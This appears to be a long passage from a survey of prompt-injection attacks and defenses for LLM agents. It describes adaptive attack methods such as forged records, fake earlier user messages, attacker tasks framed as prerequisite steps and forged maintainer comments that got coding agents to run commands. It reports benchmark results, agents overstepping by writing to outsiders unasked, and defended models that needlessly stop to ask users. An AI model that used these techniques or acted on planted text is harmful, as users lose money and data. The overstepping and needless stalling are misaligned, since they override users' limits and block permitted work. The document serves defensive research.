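The easiest way to make a model resist planted text is to change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that help the model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content so that the model keeps following it. Detectors are separate classifiers, often small language models, that read text before it reaches the agent and flag anything that resembles an attack. Training changes the weights of the agent's own model. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, for example, train it on sample attacks so that it learns to continue with the user's task.

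Defensive training can also make a model too suspicious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the user authorizes a password change and the agent can look up the verification code itself. The original model found the code and finished the task. A model with defensive training stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to finish without help.

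RAISED, their own training method, tries to avoid this. A frozen copy of the model first works through tasks with no attack present. A second copy then gets the same tasks, sometimes with an attack planted in a tool's result, and training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i D\big(q_i,\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid h'_i)\big)\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the frozen copy's probabilities for the next token at position $i$, $h'_i$ is the text before that position, with or without the attack, and $p_\theta$ gives the second copy's probabilities. $D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The loss reaches zero only if the second copy behaves as though the attack weren't there. Because many of the tasks require the agent to act on genuine guidance from a tool, the second copy can't reduce its loss by ignoring all tool results.

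On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the attack success rate against a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. Benign completion, the share of ordinary tasks the agent still finishes with the defense on and no attack present, fell by one percentage point. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, resisted attacks equally well but lowered benign completion by seven points. However, Dhouib and colleagues considered only static attacks, in which the attacker chooses the text without regard to the model that will read it.

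### What happens when the attacker adapts

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested how well 12 published defenses hold up against attackers who adapt. Ten mainly target prompt injection, and the other two mainly target jailbreaks. In all four families of attack they used, the attacker repeatedly writes a batch of texts, sees how the defended model responds, and uses the most promising texts to write the next batch.

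Gradient attacks use the model's weights to choose better tokens. Reinforcement learning attacks train a second language model to write texts that succeed. Search attacks use a language model to vary the best texts so far. For human attacks, the researchers ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. The researchers paired each defense with the attack they thought most likely to beat it.

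The ASR exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. The table gives the results for the ten injection defenses.

| Defense | How it works | Result against an automated attacker that adapts |
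|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret key | The attack got past it in every case |
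| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The rows can't be used to rank the defenses, because each test followed the set-up of that defense's original paper. The successful attack texts help explain why the defenses failed. One text that succeeded against prompt sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request, as this defense does, doesn't contradict that. Another text, which got past a detector, read like a routine note about company policy. A stricter detector might have caught it, but would also have flagged more genuine office mail. A text with no command at all would be even harder to detect.

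On a selected set of cases, the search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical human attacker would do better than the program.

The automated attackers also had advantages that the outsider emailing the office assistant lacks. When attacking detectors, for instance, they saw the detector's confidence score after every try. A success rate above 90% therefore doesn't predict how often a single email would work, but it does show that the original rates near zero were due more to weak attacks than to strong defenses.

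IterInject, the attack by Chen and colleagues that repeatedly rewrites its text in response to the agent's behavior, had fewer advantages. On AgentDojo, it used only the agent's visible behavior as feedback and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to do the rewriting. Its success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 47.8% with no defense, 18.8% when the software marked the tool results, 14.9% when the software repeated the user's request, and 4.1% with a detector. The rate was 0.4% with a defense that separates tool calls from untrusted content and so depends less on the model. Prompt defenses and detectors can therefore stop many attacks by a weaker attacker, even though a stronger one gets past them.

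Even a modest attacker can gain a lot by rewriting an attack. On a second test suite, InjectAgent, static attacks succeeded 0% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the model, and IterInject 33% to 90% of the time. Against one of those models, IterInject needed fewer than three rewrites per target on average. Chen and colleagues also report success on 5 of 9 targets in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but it was running MiniMax-M2.1, so the result is not evidence of how well Anthropic's own models resist attack.

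### Practicing on a different model

An attacker who can't practice on the real product might practice on a model they can download. Hofer and colleagues tested how well this works and whether having the weights helps. They combined five ordinary tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four settings (office work, banking, travel and workplace chat), which gave 80 cases. One of their attacks, GCG, uses the weights to choose tokens, mostly gibberish, to place around the attacker's instruction. The other, TAP, needs only text. One language model writes attacks, another scores the agent's responses, and the search continues from the best attempts.

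Access to the model's weights helped the attacks little. TAP, which doesn't use the weights, succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. GCG, which does use them, succeeded about 24% of the time. In a smaller comparison, GCG did about as well when the researchers replaced its calculations with random choices.

Knowing the user's exact task made little difference either. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time with text written for one task and 45.2% with text written to work across many. Against GPT-5, a much stronger model, both kinds succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the general text worked at least once in four attempts on 30% of the cases, compared with about 14% for the specific text. The general text never worked on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which the researchers had left out when they developed it. An attacker might therefore need to know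 roughly what the agent is for, as the outsider writing to an office assistant does.

The quality of the attacker's model mattered more. When the researchers had the smaller GPT-5-mini write the general attacks, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. A published success rate can therefore become too low as attackers get better models, even if the product under attack doesn't change.

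Hofer and colleagues tested whether an attacker could practice on a substitute model by taking GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and trying them unchanged on seven other models. The texts succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the general texts succeeded 7.7% of the time and the specific ones 1.9%.

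This suggests that someone who practices only on a small downloaded model gains little against a leading commercial one. However, the researchers ran this test only on the gibberish that GCG produces, and attacks in plain language may carry over better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a collection of 1,804 attacks from public contests. The organizer, the security company Gray Swan, chose them because they worked on many of the contests' target models.

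### The arithmetic of retries

The formula for the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries, $1-(1-p)^K$, gives these results:

| Chance per attempt ($p$) | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a model resists 99% of attempts, an outsider has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once with 20 emails and a 63% chance with 100.

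Real attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

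The likely explanation is that some cases are much harder than others. Suppose that an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half of all cases and no chance in the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in only 43% of cases, because retrying does nothing for the hopeless ones. In general, if $p$ varies between cases and stays fixed within each, the share that fall is

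$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^K\right] \le 1-(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^K$$

and the formula gives only an upper limit.

An attacker who learns from failures can exceed that limit, because $p$ rises from one attempt to the next. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, agent swarms beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios with 150 queries and in 34% with 320. If the chance of success per query had stayed constant, the 13% would have risen to only 26%. The tests covered just 100 scenarios, so some of the difference may be luck. VentureBeat reports that Shade, the automated attacker from Gray Swan that produced the Opus 4.5 figures, also learns from its failures. In that test, the hard cases evidently reduced the growth in the success rate by more than learning increased it.

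### How recent models score

Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try prompt injections on leading models, and builds a benchmark from the best submissions. The version in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, has 37 scenarios involving coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. The attackers' goals include stealing data and making payments.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
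|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most of the others. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their safeguards against injection, but reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. Any such safeguards would have favored Anthropic's competitors.

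Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for OpenAI models from an earlier version of the benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 20.8%. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on that version, compared with 4.8% in September. Gray Swan had changed the set of attacks in the meantime, and some requests to Opus 5 now went to an older model. This makes a score hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version.

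The benchmark replays old attacks, so it can't show how a model would do against an attacker who tailors attacks to it. Anthropic acknowledges this, citing Nasr and colleagues, and also reports tests with Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The table shows results for a recent version of Shade against models that reason before answering. The probes are detectors that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it.

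| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Without probes, an earlier version of Shade succeeded in only 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 on the same scenarios. After longer training on more varied attacks, Shade succeeded in 90.93%. Adding the probes cut that to 18.21%, a large improvement for a defender who expects one attempt, but Shade still succeeded at least once in every scenario.

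The results for Fable 5.1 are hard to interpret because a separate safeguard against cyber misuse redirects some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test without probes, it redirected about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was among them. Shade never succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the requests were not split at random, so those left to Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks. Users get the combined system in any case, and in this test the cyber safeguard sent attacks to a model less able to resist them.

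Attacks succeeded much less often against other products. Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 was controlling a computer screen. In a test of browser agents, attackers had ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, they succeeded at least once in 10 of them. They succeeded in none with Anthropic's auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

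Anthropic had reported a similar result for Opus 5 in July, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The September data doesn't support as strong a claim as The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even with no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be almost 3%. Anthropic also developed the September attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't revise them for the newer ones. In *BrowseSafe++*, revising the browser attacks greatly raised their success rate.

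A test result for one product doesn't show how well another resists attack, and which one resists better can change within months. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. In a test of screen control, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. By September, resistance was strong in screen control and weaker in coding, though both the models and the attackers had changed.

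A new model can also get worse in one respect while improving in most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but notes a greater tendency to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model got worse at resisting text that users paste in themselves. If a user of the office assistant copied a supplier's email into the chat and asked for a reply, an attacker's words in that email would reach the model as part of the user's own message.

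### How strong an attacker should the defender assume?

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker large amounts of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how long it takes to break. Cryptographers also rely on limits to computing power, but the attacks they rule out are far beyond any existing machine. A defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is far weaker. Testing can only prove that a defense is breakable, so a weak attacker's failure to break it is poor evidence of security.

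Attacks like these are also becoming easy to develop. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, TAP took about 0.6 hours on one high-end processor to develop an attack for a specific task, and 2.4 hours for a general one. Once somebody has found an attack, others can start from it. IterInject, for example, began with strategies that earlier researchers had extracted from submissions to a large public contest.

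Anthropic replies that its tests with Shade deliberately favor the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and every failed attempt risks alerting someone. They may also get little feedback. A stranger who emails the office assistant and hears nothing can't tell whether the model ignored the attack, a filter removed it, or the user never asked about the email.

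These limits apply mostly to the emails the attacker sends to the real user. An attacker with their own account can see how the assistant responds and try again without alerting the victim, and Hofer and colleagues found that not knowing the exact task made little difference to the attacker. The defender should therefore assume that the attacker has nearly unlimited practice and full knowledge of the design, but may assume a limited number of attempts on the real user, as the specifications for S and A do. That calculation should use the success rate of attackers who have adapted to the product, rather than that of replayed old attacks.

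Detection reduces the number of attempts only if the defender acts against the sender of a flagged email. Suppose each email has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of triggering a detector that permanently blocks the sender. The outsider's overall chance of success is then $0.01/(0.01+0.50)$, or about 2%, however many emails they plan to send. If the detector only deletes the flagged email, the outsider can keep trying, and their chance over 20 emails is 18%. Blocking helps much less if the outsider can send each email from a new address.

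## Is it enough for the model to ignore instructions found in data?

A detector can block the sender of a malicious email only if it recognizes the attack, and most detectors look for commands. Developers also train models to ignore commands in outside content. Both approaches follow from the usual definition of prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes it as a model wrongly treating an attacker's text as an instruction and doing something inconsistent with the user's task. Gong and colleagues separate the planted instruction from the outcome the attacker wants, but their definition always includes an instruction.

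*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the definition in a form that a computer can check. In one of its three models, the agent follows a plan while its context holds a list of data items, $C$. At any step, the model may pick an item $C[i]$ and try to read a tool call in it:

$$\text{injected call} = \begin{cases} \text{parse}(C[i]) & \text{if the model picks item } i \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

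The agent follows its plan, except that when $\text{parse}$ finds a call, the agent makes that call and then returns to the plan. A model that ignored every command in its data would therefore be safe by this definition. But suppose the plan includes paying a refund, and the agent takes the amount from a dishonest customer's letter. The payment isn't an injected call, because the plan already included it, but the customer still gets the money.

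### Text that passes for a trusted field

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to put the budget that Dana Ortiz approved into an agenda. The software adds several emails to the context as a structured list, using labels and punctuation to separate the messages from one another and each sender from the body. An outsider sends an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with Dana as the sender. The mail software still has one email from the outsider, but the model may read it as two, one of them from Dana. If so, it does what the user asked but uses the outsider's budget figure.

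In a data injection, as Choi and colleagues describe it, the model treats the attacker's text $D_A$ as part of the trusted data $D_T$, whereas in an instruction injection it treats $D_A$ as part of the instructions $I$. A defense that only keeps the model from treating $D_A$ as part of $I$ therefore has no effect on a data injection.

SQL injection works only if the attacker uses exactly the punctuation that the database expects, but an attack on a language model can work even with the wrong punctuation. When Choi and colleagues forged records with various wrong punctuation marks, 36% to 43% of them fooled GPT-5.2. The usual safeguard in older software, which marks an outsider's quotation marks as ordinary text, therefore gives little protection. Across six models, forged records in a common data format worked 31% to 43% of the time, and forged buttons in descriptions of web pages worked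 33% to 100% of the time. Records with an incomplete structure worked only 12% to 20% of the time.

The researchers also got three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) to run an attacker's command. The user had asked for the fix that a project's maintainer recommended, and the attacker had posted a comment imitating a maintainer's. In another demonstration, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake record of the agent fetching and reading the code, and the agents tried to accept the change without reading the real code. All three agents ask the user to confirm such actions by default, but the explanation they showed repeated the false information, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

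Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with 935 of the suite's existing instruction injections and 108 new data injections. The instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defense and between 0.0% and 0.7% across all the set-ups. The table shows how often the data injections succeeded.

| Defense | How it works | ASR for data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
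| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Detects injected text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model compare each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps before reading outside content | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds a code to field names that outsiders can't predict | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, without data tracking | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
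| Progent | Blocks tool calls that break written policies | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict version | Also restricts where untrusted data can go | 0.0% |

The detector flagged 35% of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. AlignmentCheck flagged 14 data injections for human review but gave the right reason only once. It failed because the agent was doing what the user had asked. The strict version of CaMeL stopped every attack, but benign task completion fell from 86.5% to 36.5%.

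The gap between 0.7% and 50% is partly due to the age of the attacks. AgentDojo's instruction injections are fixed texts that developers have had since 2024, and adaptive attackers have had far more success with instruction injection in other tests. The data injections were new, and the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. So the comparison doesn't prove that data injection is inherently 70 times as effective, but it shows that a model can score almost perfectly on the older test and still have a serious weakness.

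Random field names are a simple partial remedy. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the forged-button attack because it gives page elements unpredictable names. In the AgentDojo test, completion of benign tasks stayed at 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history, which the agent then included in the total. A developer could prevent that error by using ordinary code to add up the real records.

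### False evidence about the user's own task

An attacker can also corrupt a task without forging a record. In the refund dispute that Zhang and colleagues describe, the buyer's false claim appears under the buyer's own name, in evidence that the agent has to read. They call this task tampering, and count planted text as an injection if it meets three conditions:

1. The attacker controls content that the agent encounters during the ordinary task, and writes it using only what someone in their role could know or make up.
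2. The user's request settles the decision, or names a record or procedure that settles it, and the attacker wants a different result.
3. Accepting the planted content would cause a harm that the researchers specified in advance.

The refund case meets all three conditions. The buyer wrote the evidence, the user named the order record as the basis for the refund, and paying the buyer's $1,074.99 instead of the authorized $899.99 would cost the platform an extra $175.

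None of the conditions mentions a command. To find out how much the type of claim matters, Zhang and colleagues listed six kinds of belief that can affect a decision: beliefs about the goal, the rule for choosing, the consequences, the available actions, the meaning of a value, and the current facts. Any of these can justify the same overpayment. The researchers built 90 cases of this kind in office work, software development and online sales, and wrote up to three attacks on each belief in each case, for a total of 1,343. The table gives average success rates across five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

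| False belief | What the buyer might write | ASR, no defense | ASR with DRIFT's isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Policy adds the $175 repair cost to refunds for damaged items | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A smaller refund will lead to a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | The system can't process less than $1,074.99 | 19.0% | 3.9% |
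| Meaning of a value | The $899.99 shown leaves out a $175 repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | The authorized total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

One part of the DRIFT defense, the isolator, uses a language model to remove text that conflicts with the user's request from tool results. In detailed logs for two models, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective. It completely removed only 26% to 34% of the attacks that misstated a value's meaning or the current state, such as a sentence that gives a false total and looks like ordinary evidence.

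With no defense, the differences between types of false belief are less certain. False rules worked better than false objectives by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4). False states worked better than false objectives by 3.6 points, but the true difference could be zero (−3.4 to 10.9). With the isolator on, the gap between false states and false objectives was 9.7 points (5.9 to 14.0). The weakness therefore comes mainly from what the defense checks for.

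A stricter defense would have the agent ignore outside content when choosing what to do, but many tasks depend on that content. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who says "pay my latest electricity bill". The agent has to read the bill to get the amount and the account, and the bill can contain an extra charge added by an attacker.

Their defense, also called ARGUS, divides everything the agent reads into supported and suspicious passages. Before an action that changes something, it traces each value in the tool call back to the passages it came from. It allows the action only if the supported passages alone justify it and it stays within the user's request. On the researchers' own set of 320 attacks, ARGUS reduced the success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the completion rate for benign tasks fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. When people who knew its full design rewrote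 the attacks, 5.9% succeeded. They had one rewrite per attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARGUS and several other defenses against task tampering.

| Defense | Average ASR | ASR, false objective | ASR, false state | Benign completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
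| DRIFT, isolator only | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent hardly reduced the success rate, because the attacks misuse a tool that the task needs. A policy that lets the agent issue refunds will usually let it issue one for the wrong amount. In the logged runs, Progent blocked five of GLM-5's 64 harmful calls. The plan and checklist in the full version of DRIFT had the same problem and blocked none of GLM-5's 26 harmful calls.

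CaMeL has by far the lowest attack success rate, but with it the agent finished only about one ordinary task in eight. An agent that did nothing would stop every attack and finish no tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 78 papers and tested eight defenses, describes the same problem more generally. Many defenses do well on standard benchmarks by suppressing outside content, which does little harm there because the user's request already specifies the action.

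These results depend on how Zhang and colleagues adapted each defense to their agent. For CaMeL, they wrote the policies and decided which fields to trust, so an agent with better policies might complete more tasks. They also didn't let attackers adapt to the defenses, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

Telling the model which sources outrank others worked fairly well. When the prompt stated, for example, that the platform's records outrank claims by buyers and sellers, the attack success rate fell to 8.9%, with benign completion of 99.3%. But the prompt stated the same priorities that the researchers had used to design the cases, so this measure may work less well elsewhere.

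### When the claim might be true

In the refund case, the agent can look up the right answer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, focus more on cases where it can't. For example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If that is true, the agent should act on the request, but a defense that ignores everything in the email would block it.

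Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian analyze such cases with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. For example, a patient's test results may go to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. The norms depend on five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an agent's actions. On this view, an attacker falsifies one of them, such as by forging the sender or inventing an approval, and the action would be appropriate if the false information were true.

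One test of detectors used 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair were identical except for one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to act (the attack) or said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random neutral email, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No detector could have done this properly from the email alone, because whether the assistant has permission depends on what the user said.

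Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injection, did worse than the original model. When the user asked only for a summary, it still replied to 88.2% of the emails that falsely claimed permission, compared with 54.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. The false claims explain little of this, because the two models also replied to 85.1% and 49.8% of the neutral emails, respectively.

Deceptive emails succeeded far more often once the attacker could revise them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant that ran on another copy. After each attempt, a third model identified which false claims the assistant had accepted. The attacker had the assistant's system prompt and three series of up to 15 attempts at each of 150 scenarios. It got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original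 emails. The attacker most often included a fake earlier message from the user, as if the sender were replying to it. The assistant then treated the permission in that message as the user's own instruction.

The best emails also worked on other models without changes, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. However, the test favored the attacker in some ways. The system prompt told the assistant to send appropriate emails without asking the user first, and any email it sent counted as a success, even a harmless acknowledgment.

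Agents can also misjudge what they are allowed to do even when nobody is attacking them. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message asked the agent to do a task it was allowed to do and also to write to an outsider, which it was not allowed to do. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A user of the office assistant could prevent some errors by stating the limits of a task, though few people will do so every time.

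### Does this make a complete defense impossible?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. They make the argument informally and then prove a narrower version of it. Imagine two situations in which the agent sees exactly the same things, including its memory and the results of any checks. In one, the department head approved the refund. In the other, an attacker made the approval up. Since the agent can't tell the situations apart, it pays with the same probability $p$ in both. So

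$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the attacker}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the honest employee}} = 1$$

and at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. Better training can't help, because the agent has nothing else to base its decision on.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that two such situations exist, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. They note that a trusted source that can tell the agent whether the action is appropriate would remove the ambiguity. They expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents work more independently, but that is a forecast about future products and doesn't follow from the theorem.

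An independent check would defeat the most common attack in the experiment. If an email quotes an earlier message from the user, the office assistant's software can look for that message in the user's Sent folder. An outsider can't put anything there, so a forged quotation would have no match. The platform's order record would show that the refund was inflated, and a company's expense system could show whether the department head approved a trip.

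Such a check works only if the attacker can't write to the source that the software consults. Three emails that confirm one another are not independent if the same person could have sent them all. ARGUS would have this problem if a forged electricity bill were the agent's only evidence of what the user owed. A data injection could also imitate the result of the check if the model reads that result as text in its context, so ordinary code should compare the values and block the action if they differ.

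Some claims can't be checked against any record. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. The agent could ask the user. The theorem would not apply then either, but the agent would lose some independence. That loss is often small. If asking takes $5 of the user's time and paying a false invoice loses $20,000, asking is cheaper on average whenever more than one in 4,000 such invoices is false, assuming the user answers correctly.

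The theorem therefore applies to an agent that must act alone on claims it cannot check. This gives designers a reason to identify those claims and limit what the agent can do based on them.

### Who has the authority to decide

Siu and colleagues also want to replace the question of whether a text looks malicious. They propose that every action by an agent should satisfy four properties adapted from older work on computer security. The examples in the table are for version A of the office assistant.

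| Property | What it requires | An example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source authorization | Whoever issued the command has the authority to issue it | A forwards the contract because a supplier's email told it to |
| Task alignment | Someone with authority approved the agent's overall goal | The user asks for a summary of the mail, and A starts answering it |
| Action alignment | The action serves the agent's current goal | The user asks A to shorten a report, and A deletes the folder it is in |
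| Data isolation | Information stays within the boundaries set for it | A quotes one client's contract in a message to another client |

The software has to check these properties at every step, because one failure can lead to others. In an example from the paper, a help desk agent is investigating why Bob can't log in. It reads in a log entry from an outside address that Bob is an administrator and needs more access. The agent accepts this (a failure of source authorization), changes its goal to giving Bob access (task alignment), gives it to him (action alignment), and stores the false claim for later sessions (data isolation). A check at any of these points could limit the damage, but a test that covers only one session would miss the harm in later ones.

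Siu and colleagues acknowledge that software can't track all of this perfectly, but say that rough versions of each check already exist and that a company can put the most effort into the property that matters most to it. Judging whether an action serves a goal will still often require a language model, which an attacker might also fool.

Source authorization, as they define it, covers commands, but it doesn't clearly cover the buyer's statement that the authorized total is $1,074.99. The statement contains no command, and the agent's goal is still to settle the dispute. The overpayment arguably fails action alignment, but a checker would first have to know the right amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore extend authority from commands to anything that influences a decision. The buyer has no authority over the refund amount, so their statement shouldn't affect it, however they word it.

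This also separates injection from misinformation. If a supplier's email gives a false price for its own product, that is misinformation, because the supplier is the right source for its prices. If the same email falsely says that the user's manager has approved the purchase, that is an injection, because the supplier has no authority to give that approval. Similarly, a job applicant who invents a previous employer is lying about something applicants normally report themselves, but one who hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it is trying to make the recruiter's decision.

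The two cases call for different defenses. Software can reject the buyer's refund figure without knowing whether it is true, because it came from the wrong source. A rule about sources can't catch the supplier's false price, so the user needs other evidence, such as an earlier quotation or a competitor's price. The specifications for S and A already exclude false claims that a summary correctly attributes to their sender.

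The line is often unclear because users seldom say which source should settle a question. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by specifying the source in every request. A real user is more likely to say "sort out this refund", and the agent has to infer whether the order record or the buyer's letter decides the amount. A company can settle much of this in advance. For version A, the specification could require that recipients come from the user or the company directory, that budget figures come from the finance team's spreadsheet, and that no email from outside the company count as approval.

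## Which components and people can a defender trust?

The rules suggested for version A depend on other parts of the system. For example, taking budget figures only from the finance team's spreadsheet requires software that recognizes the real spreadsheet and code that applies the rule before an email goes out. These parts belong to the defense's trusted base, so the defense can fail if any of them does. Researchers disagree about what this base should contain, especially whether it should include the model.

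### Disagreement about the model

The trusted base in Dehghantanha's survey includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the software that runs the tools, the stored passwords and keys, and the company's own search index. But the survey also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" and recommends checking its output before anything runs. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* leaves the model out of the trusted base. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) trusts the user, the tools' code and the model that plans the agent's steps. *SPIDES* (2026), which describes a defense for browser agents, treats anything a model writes after reading an attacker's text as if the attacker could have written it.

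These positions conflict less than they seem to, because trusting a model can mean several things: that nobody has tampered with the weights, that the model plans sensibly when its context contains only trusted text, or that it still behaves well after reading an attacker's text. In *Optimizing Agent Planning*, the planning model needs to work only when its context is clean. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable, which the planner can pass to another tool without reading the contents. SPIDES also keeps attackers' text out of the main agent's context until the agent asks to see it. Once the agent has read that text, it is unsafe to assume good behavior, because adaptive attacks have succeeded against specially trained models.

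A defense that doesn't trust the model also protects against tampered weights. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* points out that a check on each tool call works the same way whether the call results from planted text or from a backdoor hidden in the model. Finding such backdoors is an unsolved research problem, but ordinary code can block a payment to an unapproved account without finding them.

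### The user's request

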